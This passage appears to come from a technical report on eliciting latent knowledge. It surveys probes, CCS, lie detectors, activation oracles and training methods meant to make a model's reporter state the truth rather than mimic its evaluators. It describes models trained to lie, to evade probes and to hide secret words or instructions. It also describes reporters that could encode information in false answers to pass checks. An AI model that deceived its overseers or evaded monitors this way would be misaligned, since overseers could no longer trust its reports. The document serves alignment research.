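The simplest way to choose the weights is to take the difference in means. Suppose a layer has only two activations. They average 3 and 1 on sound patches, and 1 and 2 on faulty ones. The weights are the differences, 2 and −1. The average sound patch scores 5 and the average faulty one scores 0. A new patch with activations of 2 and 1 scores 3, which is above the midpoint of 2.5, so the probe classifies it as sound. Logistic regression, another common method, searches for the weights that best predict the labels.

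The developer trains the probe on cases with trusted labels and tests it on cases where the truth and the labeler's answer differ. More easy cases would be a poor test because a probe that reads the labeler's opinion can fit them as well as one that reads the truth.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

To test probes, researchers need a model that gives false answers while still representing the true ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 quirky models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". For example, the "Bob" labels for addition problems marked a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

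The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured each probe's AUC for telling true statements from false ones, and used it instead of accuracy to calculate the performance gap recovered. The floor was a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts.

The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89 percent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. A contrast pair is two copies of a question, each followed by a different possible answer. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering 75 percent of the gap. On science questions, it recovered only 40 percent.

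The choice of layer mattered because probes on middle layers usually kept predicting the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes predicted what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe, tested on the kind of prompt it was trained on, did nearly as well as at the best layer. A developer who picks the layer where probes are most accurate on easy cases could end up with a probe that predicts the reporter's answers instead of the correct ones.

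In the reverse experiment, probes trained on Bob's answers tended to keep predicting Bob's answers in Alice's prompts, even though the models answered those prompts correctly. The models therefore seem to have represented the correct answer and Bob's answer at the same time, which a developer needs in order to probe for both.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment on Mamba, a recurrent network with 2.8 billion parameters. A recurrent network compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state, while the transformers in the original experiment can access all of it directly. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions had average AUCs of 0.71 to 0.78 on Bob's hard ones, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 for a transformer of similar size.

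Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On hard questions about who wrote a book, Mamba's own answers for Bob had an AUC of 0.21, so they usually ranked false statements above true ones, while a difference-in-means probe scored 0.82. On squaring problems, the same kind of probe scored 0.52, close to chance, although Mamba's answers for Alice scored 0.77.

### What the Bob rule leaves out

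A quirky model switches between two ways of answering, and the prompt indicates which one applies. A human simulator doesn't switch, because it predicts the labeler's opinion in easy cases too. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track the truth, and that they did not test this case.

This difference could make real simulators harder to probe. In Alice's prompts, the quirky model uses the correct answer to produce its output. In easy cases, a simulator would use the labeler's opinion instead, so a probe trained on those cases may be more likely to find the opinion. The quirky experiments are therefore better evidence about a reporter that translates easy cases and simulates hard ones than about a pure simulator.

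Bob's errors are also much simpler than an engineer's. A model can check for the word "not" without representing anyone's evidence or reasoning, whereas a simulator has to work out what the engineer would conclude. The fine-tuning covered only two characters and may have overwritten some of the model's ordinary mechanisms. Mallen and colleagues doubt that a model represents every person's knowledge in every context, and suggest repeating the experiment with ordinary preference training and prompts that don't indicate which labels are reliable.

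### Looking for truth without labels

Hard cases have no trustworthy labels, so it would be useful to find the truth without any. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for this called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

For each question, CCS gives the model one text that answers "yes" and another that answers "no". A probe turns the activations for each text into a probability that it is true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training minimizes

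(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from always answering 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. Before training, the researchers subtract the average activations for each kind of text, so the probe doesn't just detect the word "yes".

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one option. Logistic regression with correct labels reached 83.7 percent. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80. The altered prompt did not mislead most of the other models, so the experiment is a narrow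 test of whether CCS works when a model gives false answers.

The method is flawed because many properties besides truth have opposites. "The engineer would say yes" and "the engineer would say no" are also incompatible, so a probe that outputs 1 or 0 according to the engineer's opinion has a CCS loss of zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same is true of any yes-or-no property of the questions, even an arbitrary one. Since the loss cannot favor truth over such a property, the result depends on which property is easiest for the probe to learn.

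One experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods classified the reviews no better than chance, and often detected the added word instead. In a more realistic test, each prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

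In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not include her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, matched the answers she would be expected to give about companies. The other unsupervised methods usually gave the correct answer.

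These probes may not have read Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the film experiment, a probe could simply detect whether the word for Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. The experiments show that unsupervised methods can miss the truth, but they don't show that a model has a general representation of what each person believes. The researchers still expect such representations to be common in capable models because they would be useful for predicting text.

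Labels helped in these experiments, where logistic regression worked well throughout. Unlabeled hard cases did not help in the quirky models. CCS recovered 54 percent of the gap using only Alice's easy questions and 15 percent using all the questions. Its one advantage there was that it rarely switched to predicting the model's output. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a method that combines this tendency with the accuracy of supervised probes.

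### Truth, belief and likely wording

A probe that works on many datasets may still have found something that usually accompanies truth, rather than truth itself. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and an earlier supervised method and found that both failed to generalize in very basic ways. Their experiments used LLaMA 30b, according to their post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. They also argued that these methods would probably fail even if language models have beliefs.

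A probe meant to detect truth may instead detect how likely people are to say something. A developer can check for this by testing the probe on familiar falsehoods, such as "lightning never strikes the same place twice", and unfamiliar truths, such as "lightning struck the tower twice on Tuesday" (if it did), using the model's own probability for each sentence to measure familiarity. If the probe ranks the familiar falsehoods higher, it is probably detecting likely wording. To separate truth from the labeler's opinion as well, the developer needs sentences that a labeler would accept but that the model has rarely seen.

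*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use by the model. CCS enforces only a small part of coherence. Use matters most for distinguishing the two reporters, because a probe can read information that doesn't affect any of the model's answers.

Later work gives more reason to look for beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions were good enough to make degrees of belief a useful description of highly capable models. This evidence is behavioral, so it doesn't show where in the network a belief might be.

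*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that probes trained on lists of true and false statements also predict when a model will retract one of its own answers. The researchers suggest that the probes detect what the model believes, which can differ from what is true. The model's beliefs are the right target for a developer who wants a direct translator.

In the SmartVault example, the developer might find an activation that is high whenever the camera shows a diamond. It could represent "there is a diamond" or "a person would think there is a diamond". Looking at how the activation relates to the rest of the network could help the developer tell which. A representation of the diamond itself should affect predictions about the weight on the pedestal and the contents of the robber's pack. A representation of the person's opinion should depend on what the camera shows and affect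 predictions about what the person says.

Christiano and colleagues use a similar idea in their informal criteria for knowledge. They look for a feature of the model's computation that correlates with the real object, and require that this correlation help the model predict well. A feature that tracks the person's opinion can also help if the model has to predict human behavior, so the developer has to check which predictions the feature improves.

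### Lie detectors and activation oracles

Tests of newer methods show that false answers are much harder to detect when training has produced them. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two were probes on activations, one used the model's output probabilities, and one was a judge that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When a prompt gave the model a reason to lie, all four worked better on more capable models.

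Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to lie. The probes and the detector based on output probabilities did much worse than before. Only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would score 0.5). That score is partly an artifact, because Cooney had used the models' chains of thought to verify that they believed the opposite of their answers. *Did you lie?* says that most earlier models trained for such tests don't meet this standard. A human simulator's false answers also come from training, so good results on prompted lies may not carry over to human simulators.

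A model can even be trained to evade a probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) did this successfully against its own method of reading a model's knowledge, and it recommends combining the method with other checks.

Activation oracles answer plain-English questions about a model's internal state, so a developer doesn't need a new probe for each property. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations and a question as input. The oracles trained on about a million examples, in which they answered questions about the instructions the other model had received, classified texts, or predicted the words before or after a passage.

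The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to conceal something. Some models hinted at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used internal states. Other models followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle scored 59 percent on these, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier internal method. The oracles matched or beat the best competing method of any kind on three of the four tasks.

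An activation oracle is itself a reporter trained on labels, so it can fail in the same way. In the SmartVault, it could reconstruct the predicted video from the activations and answer as a person watching it would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a similar problem with text, in which an oracle can score well by reconstructing the words around an activation and answering from those.

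To guard against this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favorite foods, then gave the models only a person's name. An oracle that merely reconstructed the prompt would not learn these facts. The oracles identified them about 14 percent of the time in the open models and 35 percent in Claude Haiku 3.5, while an open model without oracle training did so about 5 percent of the time. The oracles can therefore extract some information that isn't in the text, but not reliably. They also often guess without indicating how sure they are, and they don't explain how the original model uses the information.

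### Probing for both and changing one at a time

A developer who wants to know what a reporter relies on can combine these methods in three steps.

1. Train one probe to predict whether patches are sound, using independently checked patches, and another to predict the engineer's ratings. Both training sets should include some disagreement cases, because the two targets are too similar on easy patches.
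2. Test both probes on new disagreement cases. The truth probe should follow the truth there and the other should follow the engineer's predicted rating. Probes with random weights are a useful comparison, since Mallen and colleagues found that some of them separate true from false statements reasonably well.
3. Change the activations along each probe's direction, meaning in proportion to its weights, and measure how far the reporter's answers move. Random changes of the same size show how much of the movement comes from disturbing the network.

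Mallen and colleagues tried such interventions on the quirky models. They replaced the activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − 2((*h* − *μ*)·*w*)*w*

where *μ* is the average of the activations and *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. This reflects the activations to the other side of the average, so a score above the average becomes one equally far below it. Difference-in-means directions affected the models' answers much more than those from logistic regression. In early layers, almost any reflection made the answers random. In the middle layers, where probes generalized best, the effects were fairly small. A truth direction that doesn't move the reporter is therefore weak evidence of simulation.

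The experiment measured how well the altered answers matched Bob's. Mallen and colleagues left for future work a test of whether changing the representation of Alice's answer would change what the model says for Bob. That test would be closer to what the developer needs.

Interventions are also hard to interpret when the truth and the labeler's opinion overlap. In the code-patch example, both depend on test results (X1). Suppose the network stores test results, polish (X2) and the hidden soundness property (X3) in separate activations of equal scale. The truth direction is then 0.6·X1 + 0.6·X3, and the engineer's is 0.6·X1 + 0.5·X2. The table shows how much an activation change of length 1 shifts each reporter's output, including the reporter that is 70 percent translator and 30 percent simulator.

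| Direction of the change | Translator | Mixed reporter | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.85 | +0.72 | +0.42 |
| Engineer's opinion | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.78 |
| Truth, with the engineer's opinion held fixed | +0.71 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Engineer's opinion, with the truth held fixed | 0 | +0.20 | +0.66 |

In the first two rows, every reporter responds to both directions because both changes alter the test results. A developer who tried only the truth direction might mistake the simulator for a partial translator. In the last two rows, where this overlap is removed, the translator responds only to the truth and the simulator only to the engineer's opinion. The mixed reporter responds to both, with 70 percent of the translator's response to the truth and 30 percent of the simulator's response to the opinion.

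When changing the SmartVault's representation of the diamond, the developer should keep the predictor's forecast fixed and change only what the reporter reads. If the developer changes the representation before the predictor has made its forecast, the predicted video may change as well, and a human simulator would then change its answer because of the video.

If the reporter responds only to the labeler's opinion, and the truth probe has passed its test on disagreement cases, the developer has good evidence that the reporter is simulating the labeler. If it responds to neither, it may rely on another copy of the information, or on a nonlinear pattern that the probes missed. If the truth probe fails its test, the predictor may not represent the truth, or may represent it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

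A truth probe can be useful even if it is less accurate than the labelers. Mallen and colleagues note that its errors only need to differ from theirs. Suppose the engineer is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patches, and the probe is wrong about a random 250. They will disagree on about 300 patches, which include 75 of the engineer's 100 mistakes. If the probe has instead learned to read her opinion, it will repeat most of her mistakes, so comparing the two will reveal few of them.

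## Training choices that favor reporting the world

Tests and probes can show that a reporter simulates its labelers. To train one that reports the world instead, a developer has to change the labels, how training uses them, or the kinds of solution that training favors.

### Labels from outcomes

The simplest change is to use records of what happened as labels, where they exist, instead of opinions. In the code-patch example, the developer could label each patch by the faults users report over the next six months. The engineer's preference for polished explanations would then no longer affect the labels directly.

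Research on knee pain shows how much this can matter. Radiologists grade the severity of osteoarthritis from X-rays on a decades-old scale based on studies of white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report much more pain than other patients with the same X-ray grade. The cause could be outside the knee, such as stress, or something inside the knee that the grades miss. If it is inside the knee, a model trained to reproduce the grades would miss it too.

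In 2021, researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. They used 25,049 images from 2,877 patients for training and development, and tested the network on 1,295 other patients. For each measure of severity, they then calculated how much of the racial gap in pain remained among patients with equally severe X-rays.

| Measure of severity | Remaining gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained |
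|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network trained on reported pain | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network predicted pain better than the grades did even within racial groups, so it was not simply recognizing a patient's race. The grades and other features that radiologists commonly measure accounted for only 73 percent of the variation in its predictions. It apparently also relied on signs of pain in the images that those features do not capture, but the researchers could not identify them.

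The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label. Networks trained on diverse groups explained, on average, 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grades did. A network trained on equally many images, but none from Black patients, explained only 2.3 times as much as the grades.

Pain scores also contain errors. Two people with the same pain may choose different numbers, and a bad night's sleep can change the answer. The network explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10 percent for the grades. Influences on the scores that don't show up in an X-ray act as noise, but the network could learn any that do. If heavier patients had more pain for reasons unrelated to their knees, for example, it might treat signs of body weight as signs of knee damage. The researchers checked for this problem and found no evidence of it.

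Random errors in outcomes do less lasting harm than predictable errors in opinions. Suppose users' fault reports correlate with true soundness at only 0.30, while the engineer's ratings correlate at 0.36. If the errors in the fault reports are unrelated to the patches' features, a regression on 1,000 such labels would typically produce a reporter that correlates with the truth at about 0.83, assuming it can read X3, the hidden soundness property, from the predictor. A simulator of the engineer reaches only 0.46 however many ratings it learns from. But if users hesitate to report faults in well-documented code, the reporter will learn to reward polish again.

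Outcome labels also cover only outcomes that someone eventually observes. If nobody ever discovers a theft from the SmartVault, the record will list the diamond as safe. A reporter trained on such records could learn to predict what gets recorded rather than whether the diamond was stolen.

### A loss that forgives honest answers

When people's judgments are the only labels, the developer can change how training uses them. Christiano and colleagues suggest generating an alternative to each of the reporter's answers and asking people to compare the two. The reporter's answer has a loss of 1 if people are confident that it is worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. This loss doesn't penalize an honest answer for unusual wording or for contradicting a labeler who was only guessing.

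Letting the engineers decline to judge the longest programs can remove the simulator's advantage in the earlier example of 1,000 programs that leak memory. The engineers mislabeled 80 of the 100 longest programs and 20 scattered among the rest, so the simulator matched 960 labels and the translator 900. Without the 100 longest programs, both reporters match 880 of the remaining 900 labels.

The engineers have to realize that they are unsure, though. Christiano and colleagues would train an AI critic to point out reasons a judgment might be wrong, such as a branch of the program that never frees its memory. They expect this to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both what will happen and what people will conclude. Some false alarms are acceptable, because a person who becomes unsure gives no label, and a missing label does less harm than a confidently wrong one.

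Probabilities complicate the comparison. If the reporter gives the diamond a 10 percent chance of staying in the room and it does stay, people cannot say the answer was clearly wrong. The developer can avoid this by sampling one possible future at a time from the predictor and asking the reporter about that future, in which the diamond is either there or not.

Some confident labeling mistakes will remain. Christiano and colleagues suggest using influence functions to find the influential ones, which the developer should relabel or discard. These functions use gradients of the loss to estimate how much each training example affects a given answer. Even removing every mistake would only make the two reporters fit the labels equally well again.

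### Models of the labelers' errors

Another option is to keep doubtful labels and estimate their errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes several statistical models that do this. An influential one, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates the true labels and each labeler's reliability together. It can start from the majority verdict on each item, estimate how often each labeler departs from it, recalculate the verdicts with more weight on the reliable labelers, and repeat until the estimates settle. A 2009 model called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is.

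The basic version of such a model assumes that labelers make mistakes independently. Suppose it has estimated that five engineers are each right 80 percent of the time. If four call a patch sound and one calls it faulty, and both verdicts were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 64 to 1 that the patch is sound. But suppose a polished explanation misleads each engineer 80 percent of the time when the patch is faulty. Then the most likely result is four votes to one for "sound". The model will assign the wrong answer a probability of over 98 percent, and adding more engineers would raise that probability further.

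Chew and colleagues separate a label into more parts:

Label = truth + item difficulty + labeler's tendency + momentary noise

They applied this to 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, and two months later reviewed their own and each other's answers and explanations. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous pairs. Sentence length and the number of shared words made almost no difference. The result for ambiguity is partly circular, because the researchers used the labels to identify ambiguous pairs.

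Chew and colleagues also tried counting an answer as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it. Differences between people then mattered far more than differences between sentence pairs. This comparison can help a developer decide whether to rewrite unclear items or keep each labeler's answers separate. But the four parts are hard to separate with few labelers or few repeated judgments, and neither definition of an error compares labels with an independent truth. The researchers acknowledge that people may agree because they use the same shortcut, such as relying too much on words that the two sentences share.

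### Modeling what the evaluator believes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling the belief behind each rating. It starts from an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it had grasped the ball. Ordinary training then rewards the robot for putting its hand there. If the developer knows what the raters believed, training can reward grasping instead.

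In their model, an evaluator values certain features of behavior:

Rating = sum over features of (believed strength × value)

True worth = sum over features of (actual strength × value)

The developer uses the rater's ratings and beliefs to work out how much the rater values each feature, then applies those values to what actually happened. This works only if the rater's beliefs vary enough. Suppose the features are "hand near the ball" and "ball grasped", each either 0 or 1. If the rater believes both are present in every video rated 1 and neither is present in every video rated 0, the two values must add up to 1, but the ratings don't show how much each feature contributes. A side view could settle this by showing the rater that the hand is near the ball without holding it. If the rater gives that video a 0, being near has a value of 0 and grasping has a value of 1.

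Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs cover the feature combinations that can occur in the environment. The developer must also know the features, what the evaluator believes about them, and their actual strengths. The actual strengths are the hardest to learn, because training can reward real grasping only if something can detect it when the video is misleading. Belief modeling can therefore prevent the developer from misreading the evaluator's values, but the developer still needs something like a direct translator to establish the facts.

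Lang and Forré relax the need for an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. A substitute is good enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that those beliefs allow, and if its beliefs vary enough to remove the ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large general-purpose AI model, provided a linear map can translate those features into the evaluator's. The proposal is theoretical, and they don't test it on a trained model.

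### Describing the evaluator during training

Evaluation-Conditioned Training, the method that Harris and colleagues used in their addition experiment, needs only a description of the evaluator. The developer adds this description to each training prompt, so the model can learn which behavior each kind of evaluator rewards. After training, the developer writes prompts that describe a better evaluator than any in training. The developer hopes the model will connect the flaws in its training rewards with the evaluators described in training, and stop acting on those flaws when the prompt describes the better one.

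A second experiment used an open model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on political texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written from four perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. None of the texts had an unbiased perspective, but the test prompts asked for one. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the fine-tuned model treated opposing requests on the same topic evenly.

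| Training | Pairs of requests treated evenly |
|---|---|
| Texts without descriptions | 49.8% |
| Texts with shuffled descriptions | 49.4% |
| Texts with correct descriptions | 64.8% |
| No fine-tuning | 82.0% |

Fine-tuning on slanted texts made the model much less even-handed, and the correct descriptions prevented a little under half of that loss. Refusals fell from 8.7 percent before fine-tuning to 3.8 percent after fine-tuning without descriptions, and to 0.5 percent with them. Because closely related models wrote the training texts and judged the results, Harris and colleagues treat the figures as showing only the direction of the effects.

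In the addition experiment, training prompts described evaluators with a suggestibility between 33 and 100 percent, and the main test described one with 0 percent. Accuracy was 73.8 percent with correct descriptions and 51.5 percent without any. But half the training prompts described evaluators with a suggestibility below about 67 percent, and at those levels rejecting a wrong sum already earned more than accepting it. The model therefore only had to extend what it had learned from fairly strict evaluators to stricter ones. Harris and colleagues also used tests at about 17 percent suggestibility to choose which version of a model to keep, so their procedure did not entirely exclude the stricter range.

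In hard cases, a developer may have no evaluator strict enough to reward honesty. In its 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center considered a proposal in which a reporter learns from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, numbered 1 to *N*, and then answers for evaluator 1,000. The center expected the reporter to model how its training data was produced, so the reporter might treat the number 1,000 as a mistake because no such evaluator existed.

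Harris and colleagues tentatively expect a model to take a description partly at face value, because descriptions were informative during training. They also argue that it is easier to describe how feedback is flawed than to give flawless feedback. This seems right for a known weakness such as suggestibility, but developers cannot describe a weakness they haven't noticed.

### Correcting a known cue

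A developer who already knows which cue misleads a model can reduce the model's reliance on that cue by reweighting the training examples. Wang and colleagues did this for the reward model that preferred long, formatted answers, using a method called patterning.

They first sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model. Suppose the versions that fit a certain training pair better tend to do worse on test questions where style favors the wrong answer. Giving that pair more weight would then probably make the model worse on those questions. For every training pair, the researchers calculated a number called a susceptibility:

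Susceptibility = −Cov(test loss, loss on the training pair − average training loss)

The researchers took the covariance over the altered versions of the model. If a pair has a positive susceptibility, giving it more weight should raise the test loss. They then set a target of higher loss where style favors the better answer and lower loss where it favors the worse one. They used the susceptibilities to calculate a weight for each pair that should produce this change, and retrained the model with them.

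| Reward model | Style favors the better answer | Same style | Style favors the worse answer | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Target with 3 scores | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Target with 15 scores | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With the 3-score target, the gap between questions where style helps and questions where it misleads fell from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on answers in the same style hardly changed, so the model relied less on style without becoming much better at recognizing good answers.

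The same change made the model much worse on safety questions that it should answer. Wang and colleagues traced this to a small class of training pairs, confirmed the cause with another experiment, and set separate targets for each subject area. The resulting 15-score version had the best overall accuracy on the main benchmark but lost 4.3 points on the second, so tuning the weights to one benchmark can worsen performance on another.

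The weights also reduced the bias in a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and to some extent in a model from a different family. This suggests that the weights reflect something about the training data and not just about one network.

Patterning needs a test set that already measures the bias, in which the better answers are known and style is controlled. It also cannot supply information that the labels lack, such as X3 in the code-patch example.

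### Penalizing the simulator's computation

When the labels are correct, none of these methods favors one reporter over another. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a term to the loss that penalizes something other than the reporter's answers. For each penalty, they look for a situation in which training would still favor the simulator.

A penalty on complexity might favor a translator over a simulator, especially if the developer trains a separate reporter for each kind of question. A translator needs only to find the relevant concepts in the predictor, while a simulator needs the labelers' whole model of the world to answer even one question well. But the translator's size can grow with the predictor, as in the earlier example of finding diamonds among quarks, whereas the simulator's size depends only on the labelers' model.

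**Computation time.** A simulator has to repeat the labelers' reasoning, while a translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. Suppose simulation takes a billion steps and translation takes one step for each node in the predictor's Bayes net. Translation is then faster if the net has a million nodes but slower if it has the ten trillion that Christiano and colleagues imagine.

A penalty on time could still work if answering the training questions from the labelers' evidence required very difficult reasoning. The predictor would also need to have answered the questions already, since otherwise both reporters might fail, as with an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a suitable set of questions exists, and consider this case more hopeful than the counterexample to penalizing complexity.

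**Dependence on late results.** A simulator needs the predicted video, which is the last thing the predictor computes. The developer could penalize a reporter for its own computation plus the computation required to produce whatever it reads. Suppose a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the picture later rips. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, but a simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the picture will rip.

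In the counterexample, the robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. Once the camera is certain to show a diamond, the reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether they will be right. The fastest reporter may therefore stop there and answer "safe".

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator depends on what particular nodes in its own predictor represent, while a simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it could work with many predictors. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking that it is connected to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. This check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as it would if it applied a few physical laws to a huge number of atoms.

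### Proposals from the ELK contest

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in its contest for ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, mostly for proposals that survived every counterexample it had already listed. It then described new counterexamples. The table covers the main families of prizewinning proposals.

| Proposal | Why it might favor the translator | How a bad reporter could pass |
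|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI with a task | Honest answers contain more of what the predictor knows | It encodes useful information in false answers that nobody can check |
| Penalize abrupt changes in answers between similar predictor states | The simulator's answer changes suddenly when tampering becomes invisible | If the predictor stores sentences, adding "not" is a small change that should reverse an honest answer |
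| Limit how many of the predictor's activations the reporter reads | The translator may not need the whole video | Fewer activations may be enough to tell what people will believe |
| Compress the predictor's state first | Compression may remove the details needed to simulate people | The compressor simulates people and passes on their conclusions |
| Use the reporter to change a fact in the predictor's state, then rerun the predictor | Changing a real fact should have sensible consequences | It detects the edit and describes what people would expect to follow |
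| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A small update may be enough to keep an honest reporter honest | It simulates people whenever the predictor uses a new way of modeling the world |

Some counterexamples are weaker than others. A compressor that considered every possible world might need far too much computation, and the center says this proposal does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. The counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail on real networks.

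### Heeding any reporter that raises an alarm

A developer who cannot make every training run produce a translator can train several reporters and hope that at least one is honest. The developer should reject a plan if any reporter's output indicates that the diamond is gone, rather than take a majority vote, because nine simulators would outvote one translator. The Alignment Research Center thinks that including even one direct translator in such a group would provide most of the benefit.

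Rejecting a plan whenever any reporter raises an alarm produces more false alarms. If ten reporters each independently raise a false alarm on 2 percent of safe plans, together they will reject about 18 percent of them. This is probably acceptable because the SmartVault searches through many plans. The developer would first have to remove any reporter that often raises alarms in cases known to be safe.

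Training more reporters helps only if the runs turn out differently. If each run independently had a 10 percent chance of producing a translator, ten runs would produce at least one 65 percent of the time, and 44 runs would do so 99 percent of the time. Runs with the same settings turned out differently in the addition experiment, but if training strongly favors simulation, every run may produce a simulator. Methods that train models to disagree, such as ACE, could make the reporters more varied, though they don't guarantee that any will be a translator.

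Because these choices address different failures, a developer can combine several of them.

| Training choice | Failure it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels | Labelers' mistaken opinions | Outcomes nobody observes, and predictable errors in the record |
| Forgiving loss, caveats and relabeling | Penalties for honest answers that labelers wrongly reject | The tie between reporters when labels are correct |
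| Models of labelers' errors | Individual tendencies and random mistakes | Mistakes that labelers share |
| Models of evaluators' beliefs | Rewards for behavior the evaluator misperceived | Detecting what really happened |
| Evaluation-Conditioned Training | Known weaknesses that vary between evaluators | Weaknesses that no description covers |
| Patterning | Overreliance on a cue that a benchmark measures | Unknown cues and information missing from the labels |
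| Penalties on the reporter's computation | The tie between reporters | Cases where simulation is cheaper than translation |
| Heeding any alarm | Training runs that sometimes produce simulators | A bias toward simulation in every run |
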